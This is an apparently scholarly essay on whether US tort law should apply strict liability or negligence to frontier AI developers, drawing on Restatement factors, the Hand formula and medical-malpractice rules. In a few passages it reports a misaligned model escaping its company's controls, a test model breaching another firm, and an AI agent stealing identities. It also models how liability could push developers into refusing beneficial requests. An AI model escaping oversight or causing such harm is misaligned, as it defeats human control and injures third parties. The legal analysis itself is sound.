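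Section 520 of the Second Restatement of Torts lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is dangerous enough for strict liability. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, the law professor Alan Sykes (2007) reproduces the federal appeals judge Richard Posner's illustration of these factors, *Guille v. Swan* (1822). A hot-air balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden, and the crowd that ran to help him trampled the crop. The grower recovered his loss from the balloonist.

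| Factor in § 520 | The balloon |
|---|---|
| A high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings | A bad landing was likely |
| The likelihood that the harm will be great | He could have come down on the crowd |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Ballooning was too primitive for care to prevent accidents |
| The activity is not in common usage | Few people flew balloons |
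| The activity is inappropriate to the place | New York was crowded, with emptier land nearby |
| Its dangers outweigh its value to the community | Recreational flights did not seem worth the risk |

A court can impose strict liability without finding all six factors, but one alone is not enough. Renee Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, notes that most courts first ask whether reasonable care would make the activity safe. If it would, negligence law can deal with the accidents and strict liability is unnecessary.

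The Third Restatement reduces the test to two conditions. Under § 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. An activity's location and its value to the community are no longer separate factors. An activity in common usage can never qualify under § 20, whereas the older test in § 520 lets a judge weigh common usage against the other factors. Most courts still use § 520.

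Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that made the activity abnormally dangerous. If a lorry full of dynamite runs over a pedestrian and nothing explodes, the pedestrian has to prove negligence. Similarly, a developer that is strictly liable because its model could help someone make a pathogen would not be strictly liable for the model's bad tax advice.

### The leaking tank car

The best-known modern application is Posner's (1990) opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company*. In January 1979 American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased tank car in Louisiana. Acrylonitrile, an ingredient of plastics and acrylic fibres, is flammable, highly toxic and possibly carcinogenic. The car began to leak at Indiana Harbor Belt's switching yard in suburban Chicago, and about 3,000 residents had to leave their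 homes. Nobody was hurt, but about 4,000 gallons escaped and the railroad had to spend almost $1 million on the clean-up. It sued Cyanamid for negligence and, separately, on the theory that shipping the chemical through a city was abnormally dangerous.

The trial judge agreed about the danger. He considered location the most important factor, and the yard was next to a residential area. Cyanamid pointed out that huge quantities of acrylonitrile travel every year without incident. The judge answered that care could not completely eliminate the risk of a spill, and that a spill could do great harm. Cyanamid also argued that such shipments were in common usage because they happened almost daily. The judge measured common usage by how many people made such shipments rather than how often they happened, and very few people ship acrylonitrile by the tank car.

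Posner's court reversed the decision. He first considered reasonable care and found that someone's carelessness had caused this leak. He wrote that the danger of a spill is negligible if a tank car is carefully maintained, so negligence law was adequate. He contrasted the case with *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), in which a petrol tanker had exploded and destroyed any evidence of negligence. He also saw no better route for the chemical, because American railways meet in cities and a detour might mean a longer journey on worse track. He compared living beside the yard to building a house between the runways at O'Hare airport.

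Posner thinks strict liability is useful where extra care would not prevent accidents. A company that has to pay for accidents that care cannot prevent will consider moving, changing, reducing or stopping the activity. Sykes thinks the outcome is sensible but doubts that the Restatement's factors identify the right cases. He also observes that economic theory alone rarely shows which liability rule is better.

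The two courts disagreed mainly about how far care had to reduce the risk, rather than about chemistry. The trial judge required care to remove the risk completely, while Posner was satisfied if care made it negligible. This difference would matter a lot for AI, because no developer can reduce the chance of a disaster to zero.

Both courts also treated the classification as a question of law, which the judge decides, not the jury. Unlike a jury's finding, an appeal court's ruling on a question of law can guide many later cases. One court's reading of contested evidence could therefore set the liability rule for every developer in a state until a higher court or the legislature changed it.

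Neither Restatement gives a number for "high" or "highly significant" risk, and neither makes strict liability depend on expert consensus. A judge could look for general acceptance among specialists, follow the best research, or treat one credible estimate as enough, and the choice might change the result. Weil argued for liability on the ground that people who think AI is dangerous do not have to convince everyone else in advance, but under this rule they still have to convince a judge.

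### The case for including frontier AI

Weil has argued for several years that courts should apply strict liability to frontier AI. His magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?* compares it with blasting and keeping a pet tiger, both already subject to strict liability. His academic work is more guarded. He thinks training a frontier model easily meets the condition that the activity not be in common usage, because it takes so much computing power that very few companies can do it. Whether the risk is highly significant is, he writes, "likely to be controversial". He thinks the evidence is good enough, but he accepts that no court has put a software project in this category and that courts applying existing doctrine mechanically would probably not do so. He thinks they should include frontier AI if they are persuaded that it carries a significant risk of human extinction.

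*Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript, argues that some AI failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If so, a claimant in negligence could not point to a missing precaution. Ramakrishnan, who quotes the manuscript in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that releasing the model could itself be careless.

If Weil is right about the science, AI developers are in much the same position as the balloonist, who could not have flown safely however hard he tried. Disagreement among experts about safeguards can then help a claimant. If nobody can say which safeguard works, a negligence claim may fail because the claimant cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken, but the same ignorance supports strict liability because it is evidence that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Disagreement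 about the size of the risk hurts the claimant, who has to show that the risk is high.

Weil's point is in some tension with § 20, which requires the risk to be foreseeable, because a danger that current science cannot predict sounds unforeseeable. The likely answer is that a developer can foresee a type of accident without being able to predict the particular accident. The balloonist knew he would come down somewhere in or near New York, though not exactly where. The comparison works less well for behaviour that no one has imagined.

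Henson uses nuclear energy as her model. Its developers acknowledged that it could do enormous harm that they did not fully understand, and she thinks AI developers are in the same position today. The Second Restatement treats atomic energy as carrying a major risk wherever and however people use it. Henson wants strict liability only for uses of AI that would pass the test, not for every injury that involves AI.

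Henson examines in detail an algorithm that many American health systems relied on to pick patients for extra care. A 2019 study found that it passed over Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected, because it predicted how much each patient would cost, and less had historically been spent on Black patients. Henson argues that doctors using the tool could not have detected this, since they had no access to the data behind it, and that even its creators had not understood the fault. She concludes that reasonable care could not eliminate the risk.

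Posner would probably have disagreed. The designers used predicted costs as a proxy for medical need, and they could have tested how good the proxy was. Their unnoticed error is different from a danger that nobody knows how to remove. The tool was also in wide use, which weighs against strict liability under § 520 and may rule it out under § 20. Henson proposes dropping common usage and place from the test for AI, which would make the classification easier but keep less of the existing rule. Her nuclear comparison supports strict liability for frontier models better than the health-care example does.

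### Misuse, common usage and ordinary skills

Ramakrishnan raises a problem that comes before any dispute about probability. Courts generally apply strict liability for dangerous activities to the people who carry them out, and have refused to extend it to people who sell dangerous things. An Oregon court held in *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985) that the danger has to be inherent in the activity, which ruled out a claim over the improper use of a gun. A developer is rather like a gun maker when a customer uses its model to attack a power station, but more like a blasting company when its own test releases a worm. Internal testing is therefore the better candidate for strict liability under existing law, although public debate is mostly about what happens after a model is released.

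Ramakrishnan also expects common usage to become a serious obstacle, because more companies, including some outside the United States, will soon be able to build models with dangerous capabilities. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that his company's newest model was not special and that open models from China would match its hacking abilities within a year and a half. Weil had limited his claim about common usage to current technology. The trial judge's method in the tank-car case would help Weil for a while, because a dozen companies training models is still a very small number, however many customers they have. It would stop helping once thousands of businesses could produce the same capability by modifying a free model.

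The objection is probably correct as a reading of § 20, but it has the odd consequence that a dangerous capability would stop being subject to strict liability because it had spread, just as more people were exposed to it. Posner treated common activities leniently because their hazards are unlikely to be great or impossible to control. That reasoning makes sense for driving, which people have had a century to make safer, but not for something that became common in eighteen months.

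Strict liability could be limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan accepts that designing or making new pathogens without human help could qualify and that sending e-mail efficiently could not, but he finds the cases in between hard to classify. For example, one model might be able to carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure by itself, another to find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and a third to find them only in simple code. He sees no natural boundary between these abilities. The models differ mainly in how much serious harm each is likely to cause and how good the reasons are for releasing it, and he thinks a court can examine both more openly under negligence.

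This is a strong argument against asking judges to draw the line case by case, but a weaker one against having a line at all. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is also arbitrary, since driving at 31 is not a different kind of activity. Legislatures can set arbitrary thresholds because they announce them beforehand, but a judge who announces one after the accident will find it harder to explain why the line falls there.

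### Benefits that the developer cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan's most important objection is that a company may hold back worthwhile services if it pays for all the harm its model causes but some of the benefit goes to others. The Institute for Law & AI, by contrast, argues in a commentary on a California AI bill that if frontier AI produces more social value than social cost, it should be profitable to build even when developers pay for the harm, and that sparing them that cost encourages worse innovations. This argument holds only if developers can charge for most of the value. Ramakrishnan points to vaccines, which also protect people who never buy them. Liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market.

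In a hypothetical case, a user asks a model for code that has honest uses and a few malicious ones. Answering earns the developer $1 and gives other people benefits worth $10, while the expected harm from misuse is $3. The answer is worth giving because the total benefit of $11 exceeds the expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $2 by answering, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, a court that judged the release reasonable would not make the developer pay the $3, so the model could answer.

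Weil had already argued, in his 2024 essay on tort law and AI governance, that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes for the kinds of AI development that produce them. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the decision about the code, because a developer with a large government grant would still lose $2 on the request and so would refuse it. Only a payment tied to that kind of answer would help, and he doubts any government could administer one across everything a general-purpose model does.

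Ramakrishnan is right about the incentives, but his argument is strongest for small, frequent harms. If strict liability covered only the kind of harm that makes a model abnormally dangerous, questions about medicine doses or ordinary programming would be left to negligence law. His cyber defence example is harder to answer. A freely available model that finds security holes may help some attackers and many more defenders. A developer that has to compensate every attacker's victims, with no credit for the attacks the model prevented, may decide not to publish it. Under § 520, a judge could consider those benefits once, when deciding whether the whole activity counts as abnormally dangerous. After that, the developer would pay for each injury regardless of the release's benefits.

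### One expert at 0.01% and another at 2%

Suppose a company trains a frontier model that might cause a loss of $100 billion. One expert puts the chance at 0.01% a year and another at 2%. On the lower estimate, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and the chance of at least one such loss over ten years is about 0.1%. On the higher estimate, the figures are $2 billion and about 18%. The higher estimate is not far-fetched, since it comes to roughly 10% over five years and the panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave averages at least that high for most risks, though for AI in general and not for one company.

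Averaging the experts' estimates does not solve the judge's problem. Equal weights give an expected loss of about $1 billion a year. A judge who is 90% sure that the lower estimate is right still gets $209 million, because the higher estimate is so much larger that even a 10% weight on it accounts for most of the total. Using only the more believable expert's estimate would give $10 million. Each method is defensible, but the results differ by up to a factor of a hundred.

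Before choosing between the experts, the judge should ask both how much care they assume the developer takes. Suppose the pessimist says that keeping the model off the internet during tests and screening users would reduce the chance from 2% to 0.05%. Most of the danger then comes from omitting known precautions, and under Posner's reasoning the case would return to negligence. If the 2% already assumes a careful developer, the argument for strict liability is much stronger. Surveys rarely make this distinction, so a court would need more explanation before it could use a survey figure.

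The judge should also ask what evidence supports the numbers. A percentage deserves little weight, whether high or low, if it comes with no account of how the disaster would happen. The judge should give more weight to records of similar systems escaping their controls. Ramakrishnan reports that a misaligned model used internally at a frontier company has already escaped and caused trouble outside. One escape does not establish a 2% chance of a $100 billion loss, but it makes escape, the first step toward such a loss, harder to dismiss.

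If both estimates survive this questioning, the claimant conventionally loses, because negligence is the starting point and the claimant is asking for something stricter. It may be better to compare the costs of being wrong. If the judge imposes strict liability for this kind of disaster and the sceptic is right, the company pays an average of $10 million a year, which is small for a business that spends billions on training. If the judge refuses and the pessimist is right, victims lose an average of $2 billion a year and recover only what they can prove was caused by negligence. Posner described the choice of rule as a matter of controlling accidents most effectively, which leaves room for this reasoning.

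The comparison supports a ruling limited to the catastrophic harm and the activity that threatens it. A broader ruling would again raise Ramakrishnan's concern about lost benefits, which the $10 million does not include. Even after a ruling for the claimant, managers who believe the 0.01% estimate will prepare only as much as a $10 million loss would justify, and a company that could never pay $100 billion has even less reason to prepare.

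The judge will normally decide after an accident, which is itself evidence. If the judge had thought the two experts equally likely to be right, one $100 billion loss within a year would move the odds to 200 to 1 in favour of the pessimist. A judge who had been 90% confident in the sceptic would now be about 96% confident in the pessimist. Twenty years without such a loss beforehand would weaken this only slightly. Using hindsight is more legitimate here than in a negligence case, because nobody has to decide whether the company was to blame. But § 20 still requires the risk to have been foreseeable, and most lawsuits will follow much smaller accidents, which are much weaker evidence about the chance of a $100 billion loss.

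### Statutory triggers and liability for all harm

A legislature could declare certain AI models abnormally dangerous instead of leaving the question to judges. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, takes this approach. According to the institute's accompanying summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and are powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. Strict liability applies only if such harm occurs, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

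A court applying the bill would have to determine how much computation the training took, whether the model caused the harm, and how many people died, but would not need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The parties would rarely dispute the condition about the model's power, since a model that has just caused a catastrophe was capable of causing one. Supporters would still have to persuade a majority of legislators that the danger is serious, which may be harder than persuading one judge. For models that anyone can download, the bill also limits liability to catastrophic harm that was reasonably foreseeable and occurs within five years of release, so some disputes about what experts had predicted would remain.

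The fixed numbers also have drawbacks. If an outbreak kills 99 people and stays below the other thresholds, their families must rely on other law, such as negligence. One more death would give all the families a strict liability claim. A computation threshold may also miss a smaller model that later techniques have made equally dangerous.

If strict liability depended on a list of capabilities, it would cover any model that could, for example, design a new pathogen unaided, whatever its size. But a court would need evidence that a model had the capability, and researchers disagree about how well their tests measure capabilities. Developers would have a reason to argue for narrow definitions, and perhaps to stop training just before a model met them. The legislature would also have to revise the list as new dangers appeared.

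Strict liability for all harm needs no threshold of danger, so a court would need neither the 0.01% expert nor the 2% expert. But the rule would also cover many activities that nobody considers dangerous. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet, and a university that carelessly adapts a sound model into a tool for diagnosing rare diseases and harms a patient. Under this rule, the original developer would be liable in both cases. Ramakrishnan expects virtually every court to reject that result, and it is hard to see what the developer should have done differently except offer a less useful model.

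| Rule | What the court has to decide about danger | Whose view of the danger counts | Liability if a criminal uses a fast e-mail tool to spread malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case test under § 520 or § 20 | Whether a high risk remains despite reasonable care | The judge's, after hearing experts; no fixed level of agreement | Negligence only |
| Statutory list of capabilities | Whether the model has a listed capability | The legislature's, in advance; evaluators then test the model | Negligence only, unless the capability is on the list |
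| Future of Life Institute bill | Whether the model and the harm reach the thresholds | The legislature's, in advance | Strict only if a covered model causes catastrophic harm |
| Strict liability for all harm | Nothing | Nobody's | Strict |

Rhode Island's bill avoids both the danger threshold and most of the misuse problem, because it excludes conduct that a user intended or should have foreseen. It would cover the AI agent that stole identities, but not a terrorist who uses a model to make a virus. A list of dangerous capabilities that included pathogen design would cover the terrorist but probably miss the AI agent, because stealing identities takes mostly ordinary office skills. A legislature worried about both cases would need both rules, and only the list would depend on agreement about which capabilities are dangerous.

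## Reasonable care when there is no settled practice

Where strict liability does not apply, an injured person has to show that the defendant was careless. This is easier to show for activities with a long record of accidents and familiar ways of preventing them. A company that tests or releases a new kind of AI model may have neither, and experts may disagree about whether a given safeguard has any effect.

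### The Hand formula

The best-known account of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and could have called for help in time if he had been aboard. The federal appeals judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no numbers on these, but he concluded that somebody should have been aboard during daylight working hours.

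Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and the disaster would cost $10 billion. The company should install the safeguard if it cuts the probability of the disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points, because half a percent of $10 billion is $50 million. The company's expert estimates a cut of 0.1 points, worth $10 million, while the claimant's expert estimates 5 points, worth $500 million.

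Two experts might agree completely about how dangerous a model is and still help opposite sides, if they disagree about whether a safeguard would work. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 20% helps the company if she thinks the safeguard useless, while one who puts it at 1% helps the claimant if he thinks the safeguard would prevent nearly every case.

A juror who simply adopts the more believable expert's estimate will find no breach if that expert is the company's. A juror who gives the company's expert 90% weight and the claimant's 10% gets an expected cut of 0.59 points, worth $59 million, and should find a breach. In this example, any weight above about 8% on the claimant's expert is enough. Weighting the estimates arguably fits the purpose of negligence law better, since a careful company that knew of both would not have ignored either. The weakness of this method is that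 one extreme estimate can decide the case, so the outcome can depend on whether the judge lets that expert testify.

Juries do not usually do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The instruction contains no formula and does not specify how much experts must agree.

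Expert disagreement matters less for cheap precautions than for expensive ones. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer who faces a possible loss of $200 billion and has three safety programmes to choose from. The table also includes a sceptic who thinks all the probabilities are a hundred times too high.

| Step | Extra cost | Harm prevented on Ramakrishnan's figures | Harm prevented on the sceptic's figures |
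|---|---|---|---|
| Basic programme: risk falls from 2% to 1% | $10 million | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Advanced programme: to 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Comprehensive programme: to 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million | $8 million |

On Ramakrishnan's figures, the developer should take all three steps. The sceptic would stop after the first, but still thinks leaving out the basic programme is negligent. A claimant is therefore usually better off pointing to the cheapest safeguard that would have prevented the injury than to the best one.

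The burden of a precaution can also include benefits that other people lose. If the precaution is a six-month delay, the burden includes whatever users would have gained from the model in that time, and experts may disagree about the size of that gain as much as about the danger.

### When nobody knows the probability

The Hand formula requires an estimate of the probability of harm. Economists call a risk ambiguous when its probability is unknown, as with a new technology that has no accident record. Joshua Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model under Ambiguity*, studied how liability rules affect a company facing an ambiguous risk.

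Teitelbaum's company only partly trusts its own estimate, so it gives the estimate some weight and divides the rest between the best and the worst outcome, with more on the best if it is optimistic and more on the worst if it is pessimistic. For example, a company might put the chance of disaster at 1% and give that estimate a weight of 80%. If it puts the remaining 20% entirely on nothing going wrong, it treats disaster as a 0.8% risk. If it splits the 20% evenly, it treats disaster as a 10.8% risk.

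Under strict liability, the company chooses its precautions using that distorted figure, so an optimist tends to take too little care and a pessimist too much. Under negligence, it pays nothing if it meets the court's standard of care, a reward large enough that both optimists and pessimists may choose to meet it. Teitelbaum found that neither rule is generally efficient under ambiguity, but that negligence is more robust to it.

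That result supports a negligence rule only if the court can set a sensible standard and the company can predict it. Both are doubtful when there is no settled practice, because the court would have to derive its standard from the same disputed estimates, and an optimistic company might expect the court to share its optimism.

In *Liability Law under Scientific Uncertainty* (2017), Luigi Franzoni compares negligence, which leaves an uncertain risk with the victims of a careful company, with strict liability, which puts it on the company. His model favours strict liability when the company is less averse to uncertainty than its potential victims and can estimate the probability of harm more precisely. An AI developer normally knows far more about its system than a hospital that the system's worm might attack, which fits the second condition. Teitelbaum's and Franzoni's results are compatible,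 but a legislature cannot get a single answer about frontier AI from them.

### What other companies do

A court that cannot calculate the right level of care can look at what other companies do. Hand considered how much weight to give industry practice in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed the forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most of the trade had not yet routinely adopted radio sets. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he held that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that courts make the final decision on what care requires.

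Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. Custom depends on agreement among companies, as shown by what they do, and no particular share of them has to follow a practice before it counts. Similarly, Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, unless a legislature has said otherwise.

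Radio was an easy case in one respect, because sets were available and nobody seriously doubted that a storm warning would help. AI companies and their critics, however, often disagree about whether a safeguard works. Bryan Choi (2024) argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a reasonable developer must know the commonly used techniques but need not adopt cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice. This standard is more lenient than the European development-risk defence, which presumes that a producer knows the most advanced research. An American developer might therefore not be negligent for omitting a promising safeguard published last month, even if its publication would count against a European producer's claim of ignorance.

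Choi, who teaches law and computer science, adds that reasonable care works badly as a standard where a field is deeply divided. Software engineers have argued for years about what reasonable development practice is, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists broad principles in its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, but it leaves the choice of thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges that experts have not agreed on how to measure the risks. Choi thinks commercial AI developers may agree on standard practices sooner than software engineers, because there are few of them and they use similar methods.

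Custom is also unstable when there are few companies. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma (2025) describes how Google built a facial recognition tool that could identify strangers but withheld it as too dangerous. Clearview AI then released one, although its founder had no real AI engineering talent and worked from free code and published papers. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect laxity to spread similarly among frontier developers, since one lax company gives its rivals less reason to be careful.

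Supporters of liability hope for the reverse, which Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* describes as a "race to the top" in safety. *The T.J. Hooper* gives that hope some basis. Once one developer has shown that a safeguard is affordable and works, claimants can cite it against every company that went without it. But a company may then prefer not to publicise its best safeguards, because dropping one later would look careless.

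### Rival schools of medicine

Doctors often disagree about treatment, and courts have special rules for this. The English rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam fractured his hips during electroconvulsive therapy, which a doctor gave him without a muscle relaxant or physical restraint. Some doctors used relaxants, while others thought the drugs carried their own dangers. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors skilled in that treatment accepts what he did, even if others disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

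A responsible body can be very small. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted about eleven spinal specialists as sufficient, although the country had over a thousand orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons.

The House of Lords limited how far courts must defer to expert opinion in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy with breathing trouble suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come to him. The case depended on whether a competent doctor who had come would have put a tube into his airway, and eminent experts disagreed. The Lords held that a judge must be satisfied that the opinion defending the doctor has a logical basis, and that the experts behind it have weighed the risks against the benefits. They ruled against the family, and said that a judge would only rarely be entitled to reject a sincere expert opinion.

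Many American states have a comparable "respectable minority" or "two schools of thought" rule, but they differ on how large the minority has to be. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court required support from a "considerable number" of recognised and respected professionals, but gave no figure.

Under all of these rules, disagreement among experts usually protects the defendant, but under ordinary negligence the jury can decide that one side is right. According to a Jotwell review of Choi's work, the choice for AI is between reasonable care, under which a jury evaluates the developer's conduct, and a professional standard, under which "the profession sets the bar".

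### Whether AI developers are a profession

Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, gives three conditions for treating an occupation as a profession. The work must be an inexact art that requires subjective judgment, those judgments must carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and the work must be vital to society. The third condition explains why courts tolerate so much disagreement among doctors. People need medicine even when it is uncertain, and doctors might stop offering some treatments if a jury could later choose between competing schools of thought.

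Choi thought that AI work did not yet meet the third condition, so he recommended strict liability for the time being. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would move to the malpractice standard where experts disagree and to ordinary reasonable care where they agree. In his other essay from the same year, he is more favorable to the malpractice standard, calling it arguably a better fit while practices are changing fast. The judgment that society can do without AI also weakens as more businesses rely on it.

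The first condition is easier to satisfy. Sharma describes AI engineering as a long series of decisions, many of which have no right answer. An engineer can train a model on real data, which may be biased or private, or on synthetic data, which can cause the model's learned behaviour to collapse. Setting the size of a neural network is partly guesswork, and so is testing the network.

No amount of research would settle some of these disputes. Sharma's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used in bail and sentencing to score how likely defendants were to reoffend. A high score meant a high chance of reoffending, whatever the defendant's race. But among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely to have received a higher score. Researchers showed that a program could not be racially consistent in both respects. An expert witness can explain the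 conflict to a jury but cannot show from the data which kind of consistency matters more. Under a rule like Bolam's, either choice would probably be acceptable, but a jury applying a standard of reasonable care might condemn whichever one had hurt the claimant.

Sharma wants AI engineers to be licensed and held to a malpractice standard like the one for doctors. Licensing would help settle who belongs to the profession, which Choi's three conditions leave open. Doctors qualify through examinations and work for many hospitals, but a handful of companies employ most of the people who have built a frontier model, so the responsible body supporting a developer's method might consist of the developer's own staff. An essay in Lawfare argues that independent engineers should set the standards, which would also give employees grounds to refuse to build faster than the standards allow.

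The comparison with medicine is doubtful for other reasons too. A patient accepts a risky treatment in the hope of getting better, but the hospital in the worm example got nothing from the test that wrecked its computers. Doctors who disagree about a common treatment can also compare how their patients do, but two laboratories with rival methods of preventing a rare catastrophe may both go ten years without one and learn little about whose method is better. Deference to experts makes more sense when the experts can eventually learn from experience which of them was wrong.

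### When every company may be doing too little

| Standard | Whose agreement counts, and how much | The developer followed a minority method | Every developer left out a cheap safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasonable care | Nobody's is decisive; the jury (in England, the judge) weighs experts and custom | Liable if a careful developer would have used something better | Can be liable, as in *The T.J. Hooper* |
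| Bolam, as limited by Bolitho | A responsible body of specialists, possibly a small one, with a logical case | Not liable if the reasoning holds up | Liable only if the omission has no logical defence |
| American minority rule | A respectable minority or considerable number of specialists; states differ | Not liable if enough specialists support it | Usually not liable |

The strongest reason to be wary of a professional standard for AI is that it measures each developer against the others, whose own practices may be poor. Sharma thinks that the industry is in a race to the bottom on safety, with companies cutting the teams that are supposed to make their systems responsible. She also complains that the voluntary safety commitments companies made to the White House contain no objective standard to measure them against. If she is right, courts applying a professional standard would accept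 whatever level of care the race produced. State laws that require developers to publish their safety frameworks may at least give courts written promises to compare with the developers' conduct.

Courts have occasionally found a whole profession's standard practice negligent. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held two eye specialists negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people of that age. The court's reasoning was close to a Hand calculation, since the test was cheap and harmless and the disease could cause blindness. Few courts have followed the decision.

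*Bolitho* might be more useful against AI developers than it has been against doctors. A judge can apply its logical test without knowing which safety method is best. A claimant could ask the company's expert how the evaluations would have detected the danger, and whether anyone had considered that several tests might fail for the same reason. Saying that every laboratory relies on these tests would not answer either question well.

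Choi points out that a professional standard still permits liability for practices that are obviously unacceptable. Experts may readily agree on the worst mistakes even if they cannot agree on the best safeguard, and in computer security, organisations already compile lists of such mistakes. A similar list for AI would require much less consensus than a full code of practice.

Courts may be able to decide many real cases without resolving what experts dispute. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, objects that negligence might force judges and juries to decipher cutting-edge research before they could decide what reasonable care was. His main example is OpenAI's breach of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. By his account, OpenAI had tested an advanced model with few safeguards and did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible. A jury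 would hardly need the latest research to decide whether a company should isolate and monitor a hacking test. Porcaro's objection would be much stronger for a company that had isolated and monitored its test competently and still lost control of its model.

### Whether releasing the model can be the breach

Weil argues that courts look for a missing precaution and rarely ask whether a company should have built the system at all. His argument matters most in that harder situation. If the harm came from emergent behaviour, which appears in a trained model without anyone having designed it, there may be no missing precaution, and he thinks the negligence claim would then fail. He also thinks nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so such failures may become more serious as models improve.

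Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. In Weil's SUV example, speeding is a matter of care, and making the trip at all is a matter of activity.

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil draws the wrong conclusion for AI. A decision to release a model despite a substantial remaining risk could count as too much activity, but calling it a careless release is at least as natural. He argues that courts already treat some decisions to go ahead as negligent in themselves.

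He relies partly on *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the estate of a woman who died after taking a diet drug sued the manufacturer. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company's duty of care can require it to give a warning, give a stronger one, or not sell the drug. A company breaches that duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Lord Reid said that if cricket on a ground creates a substantial risk, "then it should not be played there at all".

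The two cases establish the principle, but neither would make a claim against an AI developer easy. "Too harmful for anyone to use" is a hard test to meet when millions of people use a model without trouble. The injured woman in *Bolton* lost because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years and the chance of one hitting anyone was tiny. But Lord Reid said that the seriousness of the possible injury matters as well as its likelihood, so a developer whose model could kill thousands of people could not rely on a low probability as the cricket club did.

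Ramakrishnan concedes that judges sometimes dismiss claims that it was negligent to engage in an activity at all, either because they doubt their competence to judge the activity or because society accepts its risks. He expects them to be less lenient towards AI, because people tolerate the ordinary risks of driving but have not agreed to let companies release systems that may behave dangerously in ways no one can prevent. He adds that a developer who argued in its defence that the behaviour could not be prevented would invite punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish or deter.

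He could not find any AI developer that had tried this defence. In the lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family says that ChatGPT encouraged him, OpenAI answered that it had carried out "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" and that the model had passed. The family alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. The two sides are arguing about how good the tests were, as parties in negligence cases often do. But the case is only limited evidence against Weil, because developers can test for a chatbot's effect on a distressed user. Courts have not yet dealt with a harmful behaviour that competent testing would have missed.

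Ramakrishnan seems to be right that negligence law can apply to a decision to release a model. But when experts are divided, it is much harder to prove that the release was negligent than that a safeguard should have been added. If releasing the model in the $10 billion disaster example brings society benefits worth $1 billion, the release is negligent under the Hand formula only if the remaining chance of disaster is above 10%. For the $50 million safeguard, the claimant had to show a reduction of only 0.5 percentage points. A claimant whose expert puts the whole risk at 5% could win the case about the safeguard, if it removed most of that risk, but would lose the case about the release. Weil's objection is therefore better as a prediction about which claims will fail than as a statement of what negligence law allows.

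A claimant can often argue for a precaution that falls short of withholding the model, such as giving access to a small group first, keeping the model on the developer's own servers, or waiting three months for more tests. If waiting would have cost society $100 million, the claimant needs to show only that it would have cut the risk by one percentage point. The claimant does not have to explain the emergent behaviour, but does need some evidence that the extra months or the smaller group of users would have revealed it.

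## Harm from AI behaviour that nobody has seen before

A developer whose model behaves in a new way can defend against a negligence claim by arguing that no careful company would have foreseen the harm. In one sense that is true of every first accident, because nobody predicts all the details. Many cases therefore depend on how much of the accident the defendant should have foreseen.

### What has to be foreseeable

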